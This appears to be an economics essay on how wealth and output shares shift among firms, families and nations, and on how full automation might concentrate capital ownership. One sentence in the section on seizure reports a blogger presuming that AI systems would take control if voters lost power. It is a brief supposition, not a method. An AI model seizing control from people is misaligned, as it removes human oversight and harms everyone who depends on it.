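Economists often start from Gibrat's law, under which a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Luttmer (2008), in *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, fitted a model based on this law to American data. The model implied that the median company with more than 10,000 employees should be about 750 years old, far older than any American company.

Luttmer gets realistic ages for large firms by letting new firms with good products grow very fast at first and slow down as those products lose their edge. A firm with 10 employees would need about 690 years to catch up with a rival that has 10,000 if it grew 1 percentage point a year faster, but only about 35 years if it grew 20 points faster. Growth gaps that large can change which firm is biggest even if they don't last long. Because they fade, the newcomer soon becomes an incumbent that another firm can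 overtake.

Using Spanish records, Kochen and Guntin (2025) find in *The Origins of Top Firms* that companies that eventually reach the top 1 percent by size start out eight times larger than the rest and grow six times more in their first two decades. These companies invest heavily at the start, and their profits come late. Someone has to finance them until then, and a saver who waits to see large profits before investing will usually miss the fastest growth.

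Listed companies show a milder version of the same pattern. *Idea Rents and Firm Growth* (Boppart, Klenow and colleagues, 2026) uses share prices and later earnings to estimate how much each company contributes to economic growth. Smaller listed firms contribute substantially more than their share of sales, and the largest contribute less. The estimate depends on the paper's model of innovation, but it does not support the idea that size alone keeps a company ahead.

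### Rising concentration with changing names

Production in the United States has become more concentrated in the largest companies, even though large firms keep losing their places to others. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used a century of tax statistics to measure the largest companies' share of the economy.

| Share of all corporate assets | Early 1930s | 2018 |
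|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 percent of corporations | 70% | 97% |
| Largest 0.1 percent | 47% | 88% |

The top 1 percent's share of sales also rose by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018, according to the American Economic Association. Manufacturing and mining led the increase until the 1970s, and services, retail and wholesale have led it since.

A fixed percentage of corporations includes more companies as the total number grows, which could raise these shares even if the balance between large and small firms stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues also followed fixed numbers of firms, such as the 500 largest manufacturers, and found similar trends. In historical lists, the share of manufacturing assets held by the 100 largest manufacturers also rose, from around 20 percent in 1909 to over 50 percent by the 1970s. For that to happen, the companies in the top 100 places had to outgrow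 all other manufacturers by about 2 percentage points a year for over 60 years.

No single company needed to sustain that gap. Suppose the ten largest firms in an industry hold half its assets. Fifty years later, eight of them have dropped out of the top ten, and the two survivors hold 10 percent between them. If the eight newcomers hold 60 percent, the top ten's share has risen to 70 percent. Technology that rewards size increases the share held by the largest firms, and competition determines which firms those are. The household wealth data also showed a rising top share alongside heavy turnover on the *Forbes* list.

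Thousands of large companies can hold a growing share of the economy without any one of them dominating it. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so biggest firms tend to find weaker trends. They also find no long-run rise in profits as a percentage of sales. A large company usually has many shareholders, so its growth can concentrate production without concentrating personal wealth to the same degree.

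### The few shares behind the market's gains

A family trying to keep up with new companies by picking their shares would have had poor odds. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measures how much wealth each listed American company has created for shareholders beyond what they would have earned on Treasury bills (short-term government debt). His latest update, from March 2026, covers 1926 to 2025.

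Just 46 stocks account for nearly half of the market's gains over that century, according to *The last century was great for US stocks, but the next decade* (Morrow, 2026). In Bessembinder's figures, fewer than 4 percent of companies account for the entire net gain. Many of the others succeeded, but the group's gains and losses cancel out, so together they only matched Treasury bills. About 59 percent of companies left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports a similar pattern abroad. From 1991 to 2020, Treasury bills beat 57 percent of foreign stocks and 55 percent of American ones.

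An investor who picked 100 companies at random from the roughly 29,000 in the study would have had about an 85 percent chance of missing all 46. An old fortune still held mainly in the company that created it is less diversified than that.

The dollar totals exaggerate how much the latest winners matter, because the whole market is now far larger than it used to be. Powell reports in *Stock market concentration accelerated* that the first 91 years produced 42.6 trillion dollars of net gains and the next nine produced 48.4 trillion. A company that grew a hundredfold in the 1930s therefore adds little to the total compared with one that doubled in the 2020s. The concentration of gains in a few companies is also weak evidence of skill, since compounding luck produces a few enormous winners by itself. But it explains why an owner can hold dozens of sound companies for decades and still fall behind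 the market average.

### The British landed families

British landowners' share of wealth fell long before their wealth did. By 1910, the share of national income that came from land rents was a tenth of what it had been a century earlier. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year over that period, total rents fell by only a little over a quarter. The rest of the decline in share came from the growth of income from factories, railways, trade and city property.

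The families themselves stayed near the top for most of that time. The historian W. D. Rubinstein concluded in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners made up more than half of Britain's wealthiest people until about 1880. He used probate records, which value what people leave at death. The records omitted land in that period, so he estimated the value of estates from a survey of large landowners. Even allowing for large errors in those estimates, the old families were still among the richest after a century of industrialization.

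One reason is that many aristocrats and gentry also invested in mines, railways and urban property. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* examines what 250 landowners from three English counties left at death during and after the farm depression of the late 19th century, when cheap imported food cut rents and land values. They left an average of about £78,000 each, excluding property that family settlements reserved for later heirs. Overall, these personal fortunes held up through the depression and sometimes rose.

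Rothery credits landed families' move out of land. Laws of 1882 and 1890 let the current holder of a settled estate sell it and reinvest the proceeds elsewhere, though the new investments still belonged to the settlement. By the usual estimate, which some historians dispute, about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, mostly from gentry to their own tenants.

The records may overstate the gentry's success for two reasons. When a landowner freed capital from a settlement, it appeared in the probate figures for the first time, so personal wealth could rise without any increase in the family's total. The average also depends heavily on a few people, since the ten richest of the 250 left 38 percent of the money.

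A fortune that stayed level in pounds between 1870 and 1935 lost about three-quarters of its size relative to the British economy, because national income in pounds roughly quadrupled. Landowners who switched to railway and industrial shares avoided the worst of the fall in land values. But they bought at market prices, after founders and early backers had taken their gains, and they generally lived off the income.

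For the peerage, the titled families at the top of landed society, loss of share turned into serious loss of wealth only with the Second World War. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, collected all the available probate records of hereditary peers and found that average wealth did not fall during the farm depression, either in real terms or relative to the rest of the country. *The British aristocracy*, published in The Conversation, puts the average at over 20 million pounds in today's money in the early 20th century, later dropping to about 5 million.

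Bond and Morton find that these averages hide an earlier decline, between the wars, because governments kept giving peerages to businessmen, who were much richer than the older landed peers. Dating the decline by when peers died also places it somewhat late, since a peer who died in 1945 may have begun losing money decades before.

Like the *Fortune* list, the landed class could keep its position while individual families joined and left. New families joined its lower ranks. Rubinstein argued that few businessmen bought large estates, but F. M. L. Thompson replied that this overlooked buyers of smaller ones. Rothery's evidence supports Thompson. Many of the Hertfordshire gentry had bought their land since the late 18th century with money from banking, finance and the professions.

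The business families with new titles were richer than the families with old titles but lost more, so the difference between them disappeared over time. If an old-fashioned attachment to land had caused the peers' later decline, the business families should have done better. Bond and Morton therefore blame the political and tax climate after the war, when the top rate of inheritance tax reached 80 percent. Probate records probably overstate the decline, since families also moved money into trusts that these records miss. Bond and Morton cite Neil Cummins's estimate that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32 percent of the measured fall in the fortunes of the richest Britons up to 1992.

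Peers' wealth began to recover in the 1980s and, adjusted for inflation, is back at its Victorian level. But British income per person is now about seven times what it was in 1880, so a peer with the same real wealth as a Victorian ancestor is only a seventh as rich relative to other people. Such a family's wealth has grown about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than income per person.

### Whether an index fund solves the problem

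A Victorian landowner had no easy way to own part of every new industry. An investor can now do this for almost nothing through an index fund, which holds every company in a stock market index in proportion to its value. The investor needs no skill to find the 46 stocks that matter. According to Morrow, American shares as a whole returned 10.1 percent a year between 1926 and 2025, compared with 3.3 percent for Treasurys and about 3 percent inflation.

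But the fund can hold a company only once it lists its shares for public trading. Suppose listed companies are worth 100 trillion dollars in total and a family owns 1 percent of each. New companies then list with a combined value of 1 trillion dollars, nearly all of which their founders and early backers created from very little money. The family can sell some of its other shares to buy shares in the new companies, but it still owns only 1 trillion dollars out of 101 trillion. If new listings added 1 percent to the total every year and the family otherwise matched the growth of other shareholders' wealth, its share would fall from 1 percent to about 0.37 percent after a century.

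Some companies never list their shares. When Ma and colleagues combined the *Fortune* list with a *Forbes* list of private companies, 171 of the largest 1,000 by sales were private firms that the *Fortune* list had missed. Small businesses and most homes are also outside any stock index. Many indices count only the shares that are free to trade, so index funds together hold less of a company whose founders keep a large block. The Swedish records showed that unlisted companies do not necessarily offer better returns for their risk, but an investor who leaves them out is betting that listed ones will grow as fast.

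The later a company lists, the more of its growth an index investor misses. Amazon was worth less than $500 million when it went public in 1997, Google about $23 billion in 2004, and Facebook about $104 billion in 2012. These three are famous successes, not typical companies, but they show how large a business can now become with private money alone.

### AI companies before and after listing

The AI company Anthropic announced that investors had valued it at 61.5 billion dollars in March 2025, 183 billion that September and 380 billion in February 2026. Part of each increase was new money from investors. Excluding that money, a stake bought in March 2025 grew roughly fivefold in eleven months. The company was private throughout, so people who invested only through index funds could not buy its shares directly.

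They did own some of it indirectly, because Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, after a restructuring in October 2025. Someone who owned a millionth of every listed company therefore owned about a quarter of a millionth of OpenAI through Microsoft alone.

Index investors missed almost none of the growth of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. It has been public since 1999, so anyone with a broad American index fund received a proportional share of the gain when its market value rose from about 360 billion dollars at the end of 2022 to 5 trillion in October 2025. A newly listed company can also bring index investors large gains. If a company lists at 380 billion dollars and later reaches 5 trillion, over 90 percent of the increase in dollars comes after listing, although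 its early backers have earned a far higher percentage return.

American listed companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. If an AI company listed at $1 trillion, and investors outside the stock market had captured all of that value, an index investor's share of the enlarged total would fall by about 1.4 percent. Seventy such companies would halve that share. So far, private AI companies have reduced index investors' share much less than the founders' fortunes might suggest, because listed companies have captured so much of the growth.

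## Nations: catching up, falling behind and pulling away

Poor countries can gain on rich ones through catch-up growth, which comes from adopting existing machines and methods, whereas new firms usually need a new product to overtake old ones. Few countries have long records of their wealth, so most of the evidence on countries concerns output or income per person.

### Why poorer countries should grow faster

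Diminishing returns should help poor countries catch up even if they adopt no new technology. Suppose two countries use the same technology and have a capital share of 30 percent, but workers in one have a tenth as much capital each. In a standard model, those workers produce half as much as the others, so each unit of their capital produces five times as much. Suppose also that both countries save 20 percent of their output and that 5 percent of their capital wears out each year. If the rich country's capital is worth three years of its output, it grows by less than 2 percent a year, while the poor country's grows by 28 percent. This advantage shrinks as the poor country accumulates capital.

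Robert Solow's 1956 growth model makes this prediction, but a shortage of capital explains only part of the gap between nations. In the example, having a tenth of the capital only halves output, but *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) puts American income per person in 1990 at nearly 30 times India's. Poor countries must also differ from rich ones in technology, schooling or the quality of their institutions, and these differences may limit how rich each one can become.

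Economists distinguish two kinds of convergence. Under unconditional convergence, poorer countries grow faster than richer ones whatever their other differences. Under conditional convergence, a country grows faster the further it is below its own long-run income level. A country with an income of $9,000 per person and a long-run level of $10,000 will then probably grow more slowly than one with $30,000 and a long-run level of $60,000, so the gap between them will widen even though each is approaching its own long-run level.

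### Divergence after 1870

Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, examined whether poor countries had gained on rich ones since 1870. Most poor countries have no income records from that time, so he estimated the lowest income they could have had. He argued that no country could have had an income below $250 per person, in 1985 prices adjusted for the cost of living, because its people would have been too unhealthy for the population to grow.

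On this assumption, income in the richest country was 8.7 times that in the poorest in 1870, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45.2 times in 1990. The true increase was probably larger, since the 1870 ratio would be lower if the poorest country's income was higher than assumed. The rise from 8.7 to 45.2 is equivalent to a growth gap of about 1.4 percentage points a year for 120 years, although the poorest country was not always the same one.

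Seventeen countries that are rich today did converge with each other. Of the six poorest in 1870, five were among the six fastest-growing over the next 90 years. Pritchett warns that choosing countries by their present wealth almost guarantees this result. Japan is in the sample because it caught up, and Argentina is missing because it fell behind. The study of the richest American households in their early 50s had the same selection problem.

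### Convergence since the 1990s

Patel and colleagues found that the pattern reversed in the mid-1990s, mainly because growth in developing countries sped up. India narrowed the gap sharply. American income per person was nearly 30 times India's in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. The share of low-income countries that shrank on average also fell, from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

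The typical country gained much more slowly than India. Patel and colleagues estimate that, at the pace of 2000 to 2019, an average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income. A country with a tenth of another's income would grow only about 1 percentage point faster per year. Middle-income countries grew fastest, which is evidence against a "middle-income trap" that keeps countries from becoming rich.

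Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, found that catch-up was more than twice as fast when sub-Saharan Africa was left out. Among the other countries, the ratio of income at the 90th percentile to income at the 10th fell from 17 in 2000 to 10 in 2019. More than half of this narrowing came from physical capital and schooling, and the rest from productivity. The poorest African countries made similar gains in productivity, but their capital did not catch up relative to output. Solow's mechanism therefore seems to work where capital accumulates.

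*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) reports a similar reversal, with incomes diverging by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and converging by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. It also finds that poorer countries' schooling, policies and institutions had become more like those of rich countries. Many of the policies and institutions that predicted growth in the 1980s have since lost most of their predictive power. Kremer and colleagues suggest that countries may now differ less in their long-run income levels, which would make conditional convergence look more like unconditional convergence. They accept that the change could be temporary.

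Acemoglu and Molina (2022) object in a *Comment* that these regressions treat all countries as if they were heading for the same income. They add a separate constant for each country, called a fixed effect, to capture its lasting characteristics. The regression then tests whether a country grows faster when it is poor by its own standards, instead of whether poor countries outgrow rich ones. About 88 percent of countries converge in this sense, and Acemoglu and Molina find no major change in the speed of convergence over the decades. They attribute the apparent reversal to a statistical bias that changes over time.

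Kremer and colleagues reply that the fixed effects absorb the differences they want to study. Estimates that let each country's fixed effect change from decade to decade show these effects converging since the 1990s. For the question of who holds what share of the world economy, the simple comparison without fixed effects matters more, because a poor country that outgrows a rich one gains on it whatever the cause. Acemoglu and Molina's objection matters for forecasts, because if lasting differences between countries remain, many poor countries will stop catching up long before they are rich.

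### Signs of a stall

Recent data suggest that catch-up has stopped in much of the world. In *Global Economic Prospects* (June 2026), the World Bank expects that developing economies other than China and India will not narrow their income gap with advanced economies between 2019 and 2028. The later years of that period are forecasts. According to Fortune, the same report shows that nearly half of developing economies had not narrowed the gap since 2019.

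More than half of developing economies did narrow the gap, so these figures are less bleak than they look. The World Bank's group averages give large economies more weight, whereas Patel and colleagues count every country equally. China and India, which together have over a third of the world's people, are also exceptions.

Even the earlier convergence did little for the poorest countries. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) finds that low-income countries made no gain relative to the average between 1970 and 2019. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that about a third of measured convergence since 1960 came from rich countries falling back. His clearest case is Japan after the early 1990s.

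The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (2026) argues that the conditions behind East Asia's success are disappearing. During the Cold War, the United States gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan military protection, technology and access to its market, and mostly let them shield their domestic industries. Governments now restrict trade and technology for security reasons, and poorer countries have no clear alternative way to industrialize.

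### Shares of world output since 1500

A nation's share of the world economy depends on its population as well as its income per person. The table gives rounded shares of world output from the OECD's *The World Economy*, by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The early figures are rough estimates.

| | 1500 | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 33% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
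| India | 24% | 16% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Western Europe | 18% | 24% | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| United States | under 1% | 2% | 19% | 27% | 22% |

China produced a third of world output in 1820, the largest single-country share in the table. Its economy then grew about 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's until the early 1950s. China has since regained much of the loss, and the IMF now puts its share at about a fifth, adjusted for price differences.

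The United States had the longest run of fast growth. Between 1820 and 1950, its economy outgrew the rest of the world's by about 2.3 percentage points a year. If this gap had lasted, the country would have produced half the world's output by the 1990s. But about 1.5 points of the gap came from faster population growth, much of it through immigration, and after 1950 other countries recovered from war and adopted American methods.

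Some advantages may last far longer than any country's share of output. *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies people used in 1000 BC, at the start of the first century AD and in 1500. Places with more advanced technology in 1500 tend to be richer today.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) found in *Reversal of Fortune* that the former European colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 tend to be relatively poor today. They measured prosperity in 1500 by the share of people living in towns and by population density. The Mughal, Aztec and Inca lands were then among the richest of the future colonies, and the territories that became the United States, Canada and Australia were among the poorest. They argue that Europeans set up institutions to extract wealth from populous, prosperous places, but protected property more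 widely where they settled in large numbers.

Migration helps reconcile the two findings. Comin and colleagues find that the technology a population's ancestors had predicts its present income better than the technology once used where it now lives. Australia was poor in 1500, but most Australians descend from people who lived in technologically advanced places. Skills and institutions seem to have lasted better among groups of people than in territories, much as family status in England outlasted family fortunes.

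### How Britain and France lost their foreign assets

A nation can also own wealth in other countries. Piketty and Zucman (2014), in *Capital Is Back*, estimate that just before the First World War, British residents' foreign assets, minus what foreigners owned in Britain, were worth almost two years of national income. All British wealth came to about seven years' income, so more than a quarter of it was abroad. France's net foreign assets were worth a little over one year of its national income.

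Foreign assets worth two years of national income, earning a 5 percent return, add 10 percent to national income every year. Britain and France could therefore import more than they exported and still buy more foreign assets. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, argue that thrift only partly explains these holdings, because transfers from colonies and low prices for raw materials also helped Europe build them up.

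By 1950, the net foreign assets of Britain and France were close to zero. Britain had sold many of its investments to pay for two world wars. French savers had bought large amounts of Russian government bonds, which became worthless after the Bolsheviks refused to pay the tsar's debts in 1918. Other governments later nationalized European property, such as the Suez Canal in 1956. The owners could not collect once their own governments could not or would not use force.

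### If machines replace labour

Catch-up growth has depended on the labour of poor countries in two ways. Low wages attracted manufacturers, and because workers had little equipment, each new machine added a lot to output. Korinek and Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI and other automation could reverse the gains developing countries have made over the past half-century.

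Suppose a product takes 10 dollars of materials and an hour of work. It costs 13 dollars to make where the wage is 3 dollars an hour and 40 dollars where the wage is 30. If a robot can do the work for 2 dollars, the product costs 12 dollars in either place, and the maker saves on shipping by locating near rich customers. Korinek and Stiglitz add that new technology may reduce the need for natural resources, which many poor countries export. It may also favour a few winning firms, most of them in developed countries.

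Full automation would also remove the diminishing returns in Solow's model. Suppose one country saves 30 percent of its output and another saves 20 percent. In the standard model with a capital share of 30 percent, the first ends up about 19 percent richer, and after that both grow at the same rate. Now suppose machines do all the work and each 100 dollars of capital produces 30 dollars of output a year, however much capital there is. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the first economy grows by 4 percent a year and the second by 1 percent. The first keeps growing faster for as long as it saves a larger share of its output.

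Investors could still build automated factories in poor countries, especially where land or energy is cheap. Output there would rise, but much of the income would go to foreign owners, as it did before 1914. Poor countries could tax these owners or nationalize the factories, at the risk of losing later investment.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more hopeful. It argues that AI offers developing economies a rare path to prosperity, and that they don't need to build the largest models to benefit. Cheap AI tools on basic phones already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. These tools make workers more productive, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz are mainly concerned with technology that replaces workers. Both views could be right at different times, if AI first gives poor countries expertise they lack and later takes away their advantage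 in cheap labour.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country's lead widens by itself if growth speeds up as economies get larger. Forethought expects growth to speed up in this way once AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then turn its output directly into more labour. (Most economists, it notes, do not expect a large acceleration.) Its illustration uses the formula

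$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0 t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's initial output and $k$ is the same for everyone. The growth rate at any time is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows two countries that start with 60 and 40 percent of their combined output and grow by 3 and 2 percent in the first year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Other country's growth rate | Leader's share |
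|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

A few months later, the formula gives the leader infinite output, so real growth would have to slow before then. Most of the leader's gain in share comes at the end. If shortages of energy or materials kept growth from accelerating past 7.5 percent a year, the leader would have gained only 9 percentage points by then.

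Trade makes it harder for the leading country to pull away. Countries that trade freely work partly as one economy, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with each other, their bloc would be about three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away.

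Forethought thinks the United States could get there by leading in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. But in Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose only from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870, and a rise on that scale would take the United States to just over half. Forethought points out that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

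The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends existing export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

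A reader's LessWrong reply to Forethought argues that copying would slow sharply once AI systems did the research, because there would be no human staff to leak secrets or spy. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of a few years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

The historical evidence is mixed. Japan and South Korea caught up by copying existing technology, but many poor countries fell further behind between 1870 and 1990 even though steam engines and electric motors were widely known. Copying also takes capital, skills and working institutions, so it is more likely to keep China close to the United States than to help the poorest countries catch up.

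Once technology stopped improving, laggards could catch up even after falling far behind. Forethought suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could keep its lead permanently. If each country could claim these resources only in proportion to its share of world output, the claims would preserve existing shares.

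Forethought finds it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to overtake about $400 trillion owned by everyone else. This would take nine doublings, or nine months if its capital doubled every month. If doubling took a year, there would be nine years for rivals to copy its technology and for governments to intervene.

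Forethought's argument leaves out military force, which could decide the outcome long before growth did. A leading country might seize what it could otherwise buy, and countries that saw themselves falling behind might attack or impose an embargo while they were still strong enough. A country's military power also doesn't shrink in proportion to its share of output. Russia produces about 2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, but it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

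## What full automation would change for human owners

Poor countries have caught up by putting their labour to better use. People without capital have had a similar chance, because they can save from their wages, and wages have risen as the capital stock has grown. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove both advantages. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but would be right about an economy in which machines can do all the work.

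Full automation here means that machines can supply every good, or a close substitute for it, and that such machines are plentiful. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high. The argument depends only on those wages being small compared with income from capital.

### How the capital share could approach 100 percent

Trammell and Patel imagine a desert in which a few people own every oasis. Anyone who digs a new well sells more water but slightly lowers the price for the other owners. If they all keep digging, water eventually becomes so cheap that the owners together earn less than before, and everyone else benefits. Capital has worked in much the same way because it needs workers to use it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer.

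Robots that can do every job don't need human workers alongside them, so the millionth robot can be almost as useful as the first. Building more robots then raises their owners' total income. Wages may rise too, but more slowly, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

This could take a long time if machines became only moderately good substitutes for workers. Suppose the capital share starts at 30 percent and technology stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, capital per worker has to grow about 9,300-fold before the capital share reaches 90 percent. With an elasticity of 3, it has to grow about 96-fold. If capital per worker grew by 10 percent a year, this would take about 96 years in the first case and 48 in the second.

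Ordinary households could lose most of their share of wealth before that. Suppose a small group of owners earns no wages and saves 30 percent of its income, everyone else saves 10 percent, and all wealth earns the same return. The table shows everyone else's long-run share of the country's wealth.

| Capital share of income | Wealth owned by everyone else |
|---|---|
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 13% |
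| 95% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

As long as people earn some wages and save part of them, the owners' share of wealth levels off below 100 percent. Owners would hold all the wealth only if labour's share of income fell to zero, but a labour share of 20 percent would already leave most people with little of the country's wealth.

### Who owns the capital now

Economists often summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75.

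However, people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does not help produce robots, computers or energy. Shares in companies are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is far more concentrated. In 2023, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of all publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent.

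Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might therefore settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest they find on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would settle even at 0.95 only under their four conditions: equal tax rates, saving rates and returns, and no shocks to wealth.

If people save at different rates, their shares of wealth keep changing. The wealth of someone who lives entirely off capital grows at the return multiplied by the saving rate. At a return of 5 percent, the wealth of a person who saves 90 percent of their income grows 2 percentage points a year faster than that of a person who saves 50 percent. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent in a fully automated economy. At a return of 30 percent, the gap is 12 points. If a holder with 1 percent of all wealth saved 90 percent and everyone else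 saved 50 percent, that holder would own half of all wealth in about 38 years, instead of 230 at the 5 percent return.

They conclude that the people who would end up owning the earth are those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and can best bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They think someone who is not already rich could hope to catch up only by taking unusually large risks, and they warn that this would probably end in ruin.

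### The brakes that might still work

The claim that wages would stop holding back large fortunes follows from standard growth theory if we assume full automation. Trammell and Patel have less support for their claims about heirs, new founders and seizure.

Trammell and Patel think inheritance would matter more because children could no longer make up for a small inheritance with a good job. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. One spendthrift generation could ruin a family permanently, since its descendants could not earn the money back. They expect families to set up more trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital.

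That is a prediction about behaviour, and the pressures that ended earlier plans of this kind could still apply. Living relatives would still want the money, and courts could still side with them. But heirs would have less time to dissipate a fortune. Dividing a fortune between two heirs every 30 years slows each holding's growth by about 2.3 percentage points a year, which more than cancels a growth gap of 2 points but leaves most of a 12-point gap.

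New founders have often overtaken old fortunes because investors need their ideas and have to leave them a large share of the new company. Trammell and Patel argue that this would end once entrepreneurs were themselves capital. Whoever owned the AI system that thought of a new business would own the business from the start. Trammell and Patel also expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice.

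By this reasoning, people without capital could be shut out, but today's richest people would not necessarily remain the richest. New businesses might still succeed or fail partly by chance, and compounding luck can change owners' ranking even when none of them has any special skill. The owners who rose would come from those who already had capital to risk.

Fewer people might also have access to the best investments. By Trammell and Patel's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They link the rise to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess, and add that firms would have little reason to list their shares if a few people owned nearly all the money. But AI could also make such firms easier to value, which would help small investors, and Trammell and Patel do not claim to know which effect will be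 larger.

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that wealth will not be seized. Their forecast applies if governments do not redistribute heavily and if AI helps create a more stable world. They also suggest that revolts might fail because a robotic army could obey a ruling elite that lacks popular support. Faster growth would also shorten the period in which seizure could occur. If a holder faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, the chance of lasting 230 years is about 10 percent, but the chance of lasting 38 years is about 68 percent.

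The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows if property rights last and people keep control of their wealth and their governments. He thinks these assumptions are the least likely part of the scenario. If voters still had power, he would expect them to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. If voters had lost power, the future would depend on whoever had taken control, which he presumes would be the AI systems.

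Trammell and Patel argue in their essay that people can have political power because they are able to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their work, so democracy could survive automation. Zvi sides with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's capacity for useful violence to disappear along with their economic value. Nobody has evidence from a comparable economy, but past seizures show that legal ownership of most of a country's land or capital is worth little once the state stops enforcing it.

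### Whether accumulation would stop

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise the capital share but considers 100 percent an extreme case. It requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people, so that workers have no advantage in any task, or that capital keep growing without limit relative to labour. Such growth requires the return on one more machine, at every level of capital, to stay above the rate of depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent.

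When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the return falls as capital accumulates but never drops below a floor. The table shows this floor for an economy that starts with a capital share of 30 percent and a return of 11 percent before depreciation.

| Elasticity | Lowest possible return | If machines become twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 16% |
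| Perfect substitutes | 11% | 22% |

If capital wears out at 5 percent a year and savers require a 3 percent return, capital must earn 8 percent a year for accumulation to continue. An elasticity of substitution of 3 makes capital and labour strong substitutes, but accumulation would still stop unless machines became more productive. Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If the newest AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, the required return rises to 33 percent, and at the same elasticity machines would have to become about five and a half times as productive to earn that.

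These conditions are hard for today's machines to meet, but easier for machines that can quickly build copies of themselves. Trammell and Patel expect a return many times higher than 5 percent, which could clear even the higher hurdle for a long time, though land or energy might eventually run short. Albrecht's argument is strongest against the claim that the labour share must reach zero. It is less reassuring about inequality, because he accepts that the capital share might settle at 70 or 80 percent. In the earlier example, a capital share of 80 percent left everyone outside the small group of owners with only 13 percent of the wealth.

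### Whether people would still pay for human work

Some goods are valuable partly because a person made or performed them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such goods could keep the labour share high. His example measures enjoyment as

$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}),$$

where $K$ is the amount of machine-made goods per person and $L$ the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of enjoyment and human work only one.

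With one unit each of machine-made goods and human work, people spend about 9 percent of their budget on human work. This rises to 52 percent if machine-made goods become five times as plentiful, and to 99 percent if they become ten times as plentiful, because more machine-made goods would then add almost nothing to people's enjoyment, while human work would be as scarce as before. Even people who owned most of the machines would then receive little of the income.

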